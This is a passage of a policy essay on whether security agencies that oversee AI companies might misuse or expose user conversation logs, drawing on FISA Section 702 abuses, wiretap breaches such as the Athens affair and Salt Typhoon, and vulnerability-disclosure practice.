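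The best-known figure, more than 278,000 improper searches, comes from an April 2022 court opinion that the government released in May 2023. McBrien (2023), in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*, lists among the people searched for crime victims, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress, and Justice Department reviewers found adequate grounds for only eight of its search terms. The court complained of "broad, suspicionless queries" (quoted in EPIC, *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702*, 2023).

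The FBI had begun making changes before the public learned of this. From 2019 staff had to write down a reason for each search about an American. Later they had to opt in to searching Section 702 material, and to get approval for sensitive searches and batch jobs. In 2023 the bureau introduced escalating penalties for repeated negligence. Congress wrote several of these measures into law in April 2024 and added others. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search about an American beforehand, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days. Staff may no longer search only for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions such as evidence for defendants.

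The FBI's count of American search terms fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI calls the latest rise slight, although it is about 34%. The counts are rough because one person may account for several terms, and the FBI counts every term in a batch job as American if the batch includes a single American.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) shows that searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, but it does not treat the increase as a sign of abuse. According to the report, 98.5% of the FBI's searches about Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. If that rate still held in 2025, about a hundred of the FBI's searches about Americans that year were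 improper, compared with hundreds of thousands a few years earlier.

### The agencies' reply, and what it depends on

The agencies can fairly say that the government's own reviewers found most of these errors, that few were deliberate, and that reforms worked. FBI searches have fallen 94% since 2022, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. When the court's figure of 278,000 became public, FBI officials said they had already fixed the problems, which they blamed on a misunderstanding between FBI employees and Justice Department lawyers, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). Several officials told the inspector general they now worry that agents may be skipping searches that could reveal a threat, and the oversight board's staff heard that some agents fear for their careers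 if they make a mistake.

The inspector general largely accepted the agencies' account. By October 2025 the FBI no longer appeared to search improperly on a wide scale, and most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. But the review covered only one year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to say the problems were over. Progress had also been slow. Reviewers saw the trend in 2016, but the FBI did not change its systems until 2019, and the lawyers were still reporting serious violations in 2021.

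An auditor can only check a search if a computer has logged it and someone has written down the reason. In the years that Fine examined, the FBI did not require staff to keep signed copies of national security letters. The definition of a search also matters. The oversight board's 2026 report mentions privacy risks from a "filter function" that the FBI used to have in its main system for this material. A filter can pick out one person from messages already on the screen, and if the system does not count that as a search, auditors won't see it.

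Someone also has to read the records. The attorney general created an auditing office inside the FBI in 2020, but it has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI planned to fold it into another division, and its head resigned the next month. The FBI also considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches about Americans. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, it dropped the idea for now but kept it as an option. Outsiders also have trouble checking the auditors' work. *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs* (Dreid, 2025) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the Justice Department will not release records of one FBI audit.

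The FBI still approves searches internally. On 12 November 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a court order before anyone searches the files for an American's private communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that this would not protect people in other countries. For AI companies with customers worldwide, such a rule would leave a large share of the people in the logs unprotected.

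### The state of the overseers

The surveillance court is the only outside overseer that can order an agency to stop. The court warned in its 2022 opinion that it might substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access, as Broukhim and Jovanovic (2023) explain in *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. In February 2025 it rejected the government's first application to use Section 702 against the drug trade. It approved this use in April, after the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information. However, the court learns about violations mainly from the government's own reports.

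The court's role may also shrink now that Section 702 has lapsed. It keeps its authority over surveillance it has already approved. Once that approval expires in March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). But the Republican chairs of two Senate committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might never come before the court.

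Inspectors general have lost some of their protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Justice Department's inspector general published a review of FBI searches the following month, so the system still functions, at least in part. But anyone who takes such a post now knows they could be fired for a critical report.

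The privacy board is in the worst condition. It has five seats and needs a quorum of three to make official decisions. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, including the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board*, 2025). One seat was already empty, which left a single member, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

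The board's staff can still finish some work under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. They completed the 2026 report on Section 702 this way, without a vote by a quorum. The report concluded that the country is safer with Section 702 than without it. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the report as the product of a board from which Trump had illegally removed the other members, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Much of the report agrees with the inspector general and the court, which is a reason to trust its figures. But in 2014 the board was valuable because it was willing to tell the government that a favoured programme had achieved very little, and one member and a small staff are less likely to do that.

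Two of the dismissed members sued. The case was still open in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them. Their chances have probably fallen since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended protection against removal at independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). One of the two, Travis LeBlanc, told Just Security that Europeans were also concerned, because the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's reports.

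### Why AI logs are harder to protect

AI logs can contain far more personal information than phone records of who called whom, including people's fears, plans and things they told nobody else. Guariglia observes that AI can now combine even scattered data to reveal intimate details about a person. For instance, an AI model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their website visits, social media activity and phone location during prayers. Chatbot conversations would often include such details directly.

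AI also undermines the safeguard the FBI's improvement depends on. The approvals, audits and statistics all start when an agent types in a term that identifies an American. An analyst with AI logs could instead ask a model to list the users who seem angry enough to attack a politician. That request contains no name, so it would not count as a search about an American under the present method, yet the answer could include thousands of Americans. An agency would have to log every question its staff asked the model and every person the model picked out, and auditors would have to judge whether each question was proper.

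### A million flags

Two officials can use the same information very differently. Suppose an AI service has one billion users, and one in a million of them is planning serious harm. The company runs a detector over all conversations. It catches 99% of the people planning harm and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning serious harm | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
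| Everyone else | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| Total | 1,000,989 | 998,999,011 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,011 is correct, even though this detector is far better than anything likely to exist for such a vague target. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users, it would produce ten million false flags, and only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

A safety checker who wants to know how well the detector works could draw 5,000 flagged conversations at random, with codes in place of names, and would expect to find about five real plots. The rest would show what misleads the detector, perhaps crime novelists, chemistry students and people with a dark sense of humour. The checker could estimate how many plotters the detector misses by testing it on invented conversations. The result would be two error rates and some advice for the company. The checker would need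 names only for the few people who seemed truly dangerous, and only if the rules allowed a referral to the police.

An investigator looking for the 990 plotters has a use for all one million names. The average flagged user is nearly a thousand times as likely to be planning harm as the average user. An official who ignored the list and then failed to prevent an attack by someone on it would have a lot to explain. But at an hour per name, checking the whole list would take 500 people about a year.

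The investigator would therefore look for a second test. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and uses entirely separate information, such as travel, purchases and police reports. It would keep about 980 of the plotters and only about 1,000 of the innocent users. Roughly half the people on the new list would be dangerous, and a police force could investigate all of them. This is the best argument for letting investigators reuse the logs, and anyone who opposes reuse has to accept that some of those plotters might succeed.

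However, to run the second test, the agency would have to gather more information about a million people, almost all of them innocent. A second AI model reading the same conversations could not replace that test, because if one model wrongly flagged a novelist, the other probably would too. No judge should regard a chance of one in 1,011 as probable cause, so police could not get a warrant for each account based on a flag alone. An agency that already held the logs might not need a warrant, just as the FBI does not need one to search Section 702 files for an American.

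### Would a security agency reuse the logs?

The argument that an agency would use oversight logs for other purposes starts from their usefulness to investigators. The ChatGPT warrant and the rise in government requests to OpenAI make that usefulness hard to dispute.

It also assumes that the agency keeps the logs in a searchable form. This is likely unless a rule or the company prevents it, because storage is cheap and an old log may help explain a later incident. Companies can limit what an agency obtains by storing less. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the dates when the user opened the account and last connected. An AI company usually has to read a prompt to answer it, but it does not have to store the prompt for long.

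The argument also requires that the rules permit the new use, or that officials change them under pressure. Congress loosened the conditions for national security letters within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and a serious attack planned with a chatbot's help would create similar pressure. But rules have also become stricter. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and banned most FBI searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target in 2017, and Congress has since prohibited the practice. This record gives reason to expect repeated pressure to widen the permitted purposes, but not a steady loosening of the rules.

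Overseers would probably notice misuse late. The NSA checked phone records against its improper list for almost three years before the court found out, and the FBI's violations continued for about five years after reviewers first saw them increase. The privacy board is down to one member, so there are now fewer people to notice misuse.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a security agency's oversight role will give it logs that identify users. An agency can do most safety checks without knowing users' names. The June order gives the government access to models but does not mention logs, and no public evidence shows that the NSA or any other security agency has obtained user data through a safety review. In the historical cases, agencies collected the information for intelligence or criminal investigations from the start, so the cases are better evidence of how agencies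 treat their own files than of how they would treat records obtained through inspections. Whether the order's reviews extend to logs may depend on the framework that the White House has refused to publish.

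## Access built in for officials: lessons from wiretapping

An agency could obey every rule about AI logs and still put the logs at risk, because outsiders who find a permanent access route built for officials can use it too. Telephone companies have been required for decades to be able to tap a customer's calls when a court orders it, and intruders have repeatedly targeted the equipment that does this.

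### How a telephone tap works

Lawful intercept is the engineers' term for a capability built into a network that lets authorised officials tap it. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how it works in switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A switch is the computer that connects one telephone line to another. A police officer gets a warrant from a court and takes it to the phone company, where an employee enters the suspect's number in a management program. Interception software inside the switch then copies the suspect's calls and sends the copy down a line to the police.

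The management program keeps a list of the taps staff have requested, and the switch keeps a list of the taps that are running. An auditor can compare the two lists, and a tap that is running without a request is probably illegal.

A wiretap at a phone company's switch works only if the company has access to the unencrypted call. Mobile phones encrypt the radio link to the nearest mast, but the call then crosses the company's network without encryption. If the callers' phones encrypted the call end to end, the switch could copy only data that the company couldn't decrypt.

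### The US law of 1994

For much of the twentieth century, American police could tap a phone by attaching a wire to the suspect's line. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder. In 1992, according to *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Congress responded in October 1994 by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

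The act requires a phone company to be able to intercept one customer's communications without taking anyone else's. The company must also be able to supply the numbers the customer calls and deliver everything to a government site away from its own premises. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

CALEA also limits officials, who cannot dictate the design of the equipment. A tap inside the company's switching premises needs a court order or other lawful authority, and a company employee has to take part in activating it. The company does not have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

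CALEA exempts "information services", so it originally did not cover most of the internet. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, extended the act to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The act does not appear to cover chatbots, so an AI company does not have to design its service for tapping as a phone company does.

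### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration had already tried another approach to encryption, the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury, so that neither agency could decrypt a call alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in encrypted form. Police with a warrant could record the block, obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the conversation.

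In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the scheme. The receiving chip tested whether the block was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore keep trying false blocks until one passed, and then have strong encryption that the police could not undo.

Few people bought Clipper phones. The algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not check how secure it was, and foreign customers had little reason to want a device whose keys the US government held. The government gave up on the chip, and by 2000 it had also abandoned its wider plan to have trusted third parties store keys for the police, which industry and some American allies opposed.

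The Clipper episode is better evidence of how hard such systems are to design than of the threat from intruders, since nobody is known to have stolen the keys. Some of the world's best codemakers built the system, and an outsider found a serious flaw in little more than a year.

### The Athens taps

In Greece, intruders used interception software against the government. Vodafone Greece had not bought Ericsson's wiretapping option, but an upgrade its technicians installed in early 2003 included the software that copies calls, without the management program. Vodafone's switches could therefore tap its customers, but the company had no list of authorised requests to compare with the active taps.

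In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics opened, somebody installed software in three of Vodafone's switches, and in a fourth that October. The software started taps directly, kept its own list of tapped numbers, and hid itself from the commands that technicians used to inspect the switches. It sent copies of the calls to other mobile phones. The targets were about a hundred people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy.

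The intrusion came to light after the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and some text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and told Vodafone on 4 March that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone removed the software within days. This probably warned the intruders, and investigators lost the chance to locate the phones receiving the calls. Vodafone also lost access logs during an upgrade and destroyed old visitor books on its usual schedule. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official who had worked in Athens, but nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

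The intruders only had to take control of Ericsson's software, which already did the copying. They might have found another way to listen without it, since they were skilled enough to write the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure type of computer. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze saw the case as evidence that interception equipment becomes an inviting target. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed and stressed the importance of logging.

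Officials could only partly blame the missing audit for the failure to catch the intruders, because software that could hide from Vodafone's technicians might also have falsified an audit that ran on the same switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest keeping the records on a separate computer with its own software.

Insiders can also misuse the equipment. According to Abelson and colleagues, staff at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians. The staff seem to have done it for money. A good defence against foreign hackers would not have stopped them.

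### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. According to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), the group, known as Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine major US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The whole campaign hit hundreds of companies, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely escaped because its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system at a data centre and cut its cable.

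The FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. Gallagher reports that the hackers targeted the phones of top politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

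The court-ordered wiretap material may have been the most useful to China, even though it was probably a small part of the total. Chinese intelligence could use a list of tapped numbers to learn which of its agents the FBI had found and, by omission, which it had missed.

However, the hackers do not seem to have got in through the wiretap systems. In 2025 American and allied agencies said that the group usually exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment. Phone companies would have had the stolen call records even without CALEA, because they keep them for their own business. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that intruders value a wiretap system once inside a network, but weaker evidence that such a system makes the network easier to enter. It is not publicly established whether the hackers used the wiretap equipment to listen to anyone.

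The government had been warned about the networks' general weakness. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities", and the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said, in a statement quoted by Gallagher, that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is doubtful, because Congress did not pass such standards even after the hacks became public. Wyden's own bill made no progress, according to a commentator quoted in CPO Magazine.

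The same commentator complains that CALEA required wiretap capability but never required anyone to secure it against adversaries. This is slightly unfair, because the law does require companies to prevent unauthorised taps. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted this as requiring them to protect their networks against intruders generally, but it withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership.

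Some of China's access to American networks may be harder to remove. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is suspicious, though traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

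Intruders have since reached the FBI's end of the wiretap system too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network, which it uses to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance. The affected system was unclassified but held the results of surveillance orders, such as records of the numbers a suspect had dialled, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that it held personal details of people under investigation. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’* reports that investigators suspect hackers working for the Chinese state. The results of a wiretap could therefore be stolen from the FBI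 even if the phone company's own systems were secure.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice". According to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, this is a secret order to change a service so that the state can use its surveillance powers on it. Officials still need separate authority to obtain anybody's data. The act bars the company from revealing the notice, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

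Apple received such a notice in January 2025 about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of iCloud, its online storage and backup service. When a customer turns the feature on, the keys exist only on the customer's own devices, so Apple has nothing readable to give the police. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February, so it can still decrypt British customers' backups when it receives a warrant. However, a thief who stole Apple's keys could also decrypt them.

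The original order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The Trump administration objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Within weeks the Home Office issued another notice, limited to British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about British surveillance, dismissed Apple's original claim in October because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

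For almost two years the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this position and stated that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They have not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges also quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president about the matter but not Congress.

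The government says that it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long used to help the police (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). This differs from a phone tap that feeds a police line, because Apple's staff would do the decrypting. There is no public evidence that an intruder has exploited the change. But British customers who wanted the stronger protection can no longer have it, even if the police never take an interest in them.

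A home secretary could try to use the same power on an AI company. The act plausibly covers chatbots, so a notice might require a company to keep its users' conversations readable, even if it had planned to encrypt them or delete them at once.

### The argument against built-in access

*Keys under doormats* is the best-known statement of the security argument. Its 15 authors, including Blaze and Bellovin, are computer scientists and security specialists, many of whom had analysed the Clipper proposal and its successors in 1997. They were answering James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister. Both wanted companies to be able to produce readable messages whenever the proper authority approved it. The article calls this "exceptional access".

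Modern messaging services delete each key soon after using it, so somebody who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Abelson and colleagues first object that if the police must be able to read those messages, somebody has to store a key that unlocks them, and a thief could steal it. The British government answers that a judge can already authorise a search of a home, a parcel or a car, and that the online world should be no different. This is a fair argument about what the police should be allowed to see, but it does not address the technical problem, because a warrant to search one house does not require builders to keep a key to every house.

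Another argument against exceptional access is that it makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Officials would also want to use it secretly, which makes testing harder. The evidence for this argument is strong. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing. In 2010 an IBM researcher found that Cisco's design for tapping internet traffic was insecure. By then, several European carriers had installed versions of it.

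Comey argued that companies should design access in from the start, because improvising it later would be more dangerous. He was probably right about the danger of improvising, but the switches the NSA tested had been designed for wiretapping and still had problems.

In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed something narrower. A messaging company would secretly add an official to a suspect's chat or call without changing the encryption. There would be no master key to steal, but the app would have to hide the extra participant, so no user could fully trust its list of who was in a conversation. Martin reports that the GCHQ officials expected the details of any such scheme to become public and did not think criminals would simply switch to other services. If they were right, governments could let outsiders examine a design before using it, which would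 partly answer the objection about testing.

Abelson and colleagues also argue that exceptional access creates concentrated targets. Anyone who stole the police's credentials could read whatever the police could read. Such valuable keys are usually kept offline or divided among several people, but both are difficult when the police want quick access. They cite Chinese agents who hacked Google and got into its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching.

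Companies such as Apple already guard the keys that certify their software updates, which a thief could use to do enormous damage. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, suggested that a phone maker could protect unlocking keys in the same way and use them only on phones that the police physically held. This would rule out remote mass surveillance. But a company certifies updates fairly rarely, while police forces would send it thousands of phones. Its staff would have to use the protected keys all the time and tell real warrants from forged ones.

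The last premise is that if American police get exceptional access, Britain, China and others will demand it too, and each additional user brings more credentials to steal. Law enforcement agencies can reply that governments already negotiate such demands, as Britain and the United States have done for ordinary data requests. The Apple case gives some support to both sides. Britain demanded access to the data of customers worldwide, but later accepted a narrower order under pressure from an ally.

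Abelson and colleagues conclude that legislators should reject exceptional access unless its supporters produce a concrete design that outsiders can examine. That demand is reasonable, but they offer less evidence about how often built-in access is exploited. They mention "a small but troubling number of cases" in which somebody exploited wiretap requirements. American judges approve around two thousand wiretaps a year in criminal cases, and the vast majority cause no known breach. Abelson and colleagues also don't weigh the risks against crimes that the police fail to solve, beyond noting that surveillance has become more effective since the FBI's gloomy forecast of 1992.

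### Does the argument apply to AI companies?

Much of the debate about exceptional access concerns encryption, which matters less for AI. A company's servers generally have to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the company can provide readable logs without a master key. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an exception. Apple designed it to delete each request after answering it and to prevent even its own staff from reading it. A rule that officials must always be able to see recent logs would make such a service impossible.

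The rest of the argument also applies to AI companies. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis covers systems that give officials direct access to unencrypted data, and their example is police who want rapid, automated access to social networks. An AI company's conversation logs are a very similar case.

However, an AI company already holds logs and model weights that hackers want, so a connection for officials should be judged by the risk it adds. It adds another route into the company's systems, which engineers have to secure and maintain. It probably also adds a second copy of the data at the agency, where intruders can look for it, as they did at the FBI. And if investigators use the connection to look up particular people, it creates a new list of those people, like the lists that intruders went after at Google and the phone companies.

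A permanent feed of user logs would carry the most risk, and in some ways it would be worse than a phone tap. CALEA requires companies to separate one customer's calls from everybody else's, and a tap collects nothing from before it starts. A feed of logs from an AI company would contain all its users' conversations, going back as far as the company had stored them. If the company kept 30 days of logs, an intruder with one hour of access could take all 30 days. The company could reduce the danger by removing names and sending only a sample, but people often identify themselves in what they type.

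The audit would also be weaker if the company could not record what officials did. If the European Commission made a company switch off logging of the Commission's own access during an evaluation, the company might not notice an intruder using the Commission's credentials. Vodafone was in a similar position in 2004, when it had interception software but no list of authorised taps. Somebody other than the company would need to keep a reliable record on a computer the intruder could not alter.

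A permanent channel for copying model weights would be dangerous even though weights are not a collection of users' records. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold its weights, so that a theft would take long enough for staff to notice. A fast channel for officials would need an exemption from that limit, and a thief would look for the exemption and need to exploit it only once.

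A standing account for questioning a model carries less risk, because only answers leave the company. The risk still depends on the model. Anyone who stole a tester's password to a version without safeguards could use that version for hacking until somebody noticed. The company could then close the account, which is much easier than recovering stolen weights.

The comparison with wiretapping does not hold when access is occasional and stays inside the company. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face attack and left behind no connection that anyone could take over. Tests that use invented questions also do not expose users' conversations. They can still produce sensitive results, including working attacks on real software, but a company can store those separately and does not need to give officials a permanent connection to them.

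The most advanced AI models also come from only a handful of developers, whereas wiretap rules apply to a great many phone companies, some of them small and poorly defended. A government could inspect its connections to a few developers far more thoroughly than thousands of telephone switches. But a break-in at one developer could expose hundreds of millions of people, and several governments may want a connection to each developer.

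The American review could resemble a wiretap system or differ from one, because the June order doesn't specify the technical form of access. If the company opens an account for each 30-day review and closes it afterwards, the two have little in common. But a developer that released a covered model every two months could be giving the government access to its systems for half the year, and its engineers might find it easier to leave the connection in place.

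## When the agency that checks AI also wants to exploit it

A security agency can create a danger even if nobody breaks in and every official obeys the rules. The NSA has a dual mission to break into foreign systems and protect American ones. These goals conflict whenever the US and its targets use the same products. Suppose the agency finds a flaw in a popular office firewall. If it tells the maker, American banks and hospitals become safer, but so do the Chinese and Russian ministries that use the firewall. If it keeps quiet, it can get into those ministries, but the banks and hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

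This conflict differs from corruption, in which an official trades a public decision for private gain, and from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be checking, often because its staff hope to work there later. An NSA analyst who argues for keeping a flaw secret gains nothing personally and may be right. The advice follows from the analyst's job, so bans on gifts or on moving to industry would not change it. And while a captured regulator is usually too lenient, an agency with a dual mission might be too strict with a developer, too lenient, or silent, depending on what helps its operations.

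### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret to exploit ("equities" here means agencies' stakes in a decision). The government wrote the first version in 2010, revived it in 2014 and published a full charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

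Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. The CIA, ODNI, the Justice Department and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, have the most obvious uses for a secret flaw. The others are the Treasury, State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the White House budget office. A White House official oversees the process, but the NSA runs its secretariat.

An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the board's other members within one business day, and they then have five business days to object. If any of them objects, experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to reach agreement before the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to more senior officials. If the board decides to disclose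 the flaw, the product's maker should normally be told within another seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision after a year.

The charter lists four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. The second group, which can favor keeping the flaw secret, includes its value for spying, military operations and police work, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The last two groups cover the harm to relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter describes disclosure as "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

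The agencies that hack are formally in the minority, but the agency that found a flaw usually knows the most about how to exploit it, so the others have to rely partly on its account. There are also exceptions, such as agreements with foreign partners or sellers, which can restrict disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, so it had nothing to submit. For flaws in encryption that the NSA has approved, the charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting them.

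The government has published few figures on how many flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that makers had already fixed some of the rest. The first public count under the charter covers the 2023 fiscal year, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. It had kept 10 of these in earlier years, so the yearly review does sometimes change the outcome. But the government did not publish the number it kept. The figures also leave out how serious each flaw was, so the NSA could disclose 91% of its flaws and still keep the most dangerous ones.

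### The flaw behind WannaCry

The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploits secret for more than five years. One former employee compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite", and others said the intelligence it gathered was extraordinary. Some officials had discussed telling Microsoft because the flaw was so dangerous, but the agency told the company only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool and two months before WannaCry.

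This is a hard case because both sides have strong arguments. The intelligence was apparently valuable, although outsiders cannot check this. Earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone, since WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch released two months earlier. But if owners had had five years instead of two months, far more of them would have updated or replaced their machines.

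The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely somebody else is to find it. Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, examined a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of reported flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered each year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% using RAND's estimate and between 56% and 67% using the higher one.

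An adversary can also learn about a flaw by watching someone use it. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used variants of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group had probably observed an attack that used the tools and copied them. One of the flaws the group used was among those Microsoft fixed in March 2017. Keeping a flaw secret for a short time for a particular operation can be reasonable, but the risks build up each year, and the NSA had been taking them for about five years by the time of the theft.

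### China's 48-hour rule

The American process mostly concerns flaws that the government finds or buys, while China's government also collects flaws that companies find in their own products. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report each flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. A repair often takes weeks or months, so the government usually knows about the flaw while it can still be exploited. The same rules restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before a repair is ready, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

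The government has enforced this approach. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that runs on servers worldwide, to the volunteers abroad who maintain the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that China's industry ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency team, whose listed partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that Chinese spies can get the reports, but it does not prove that they have turned any of them into an attack.

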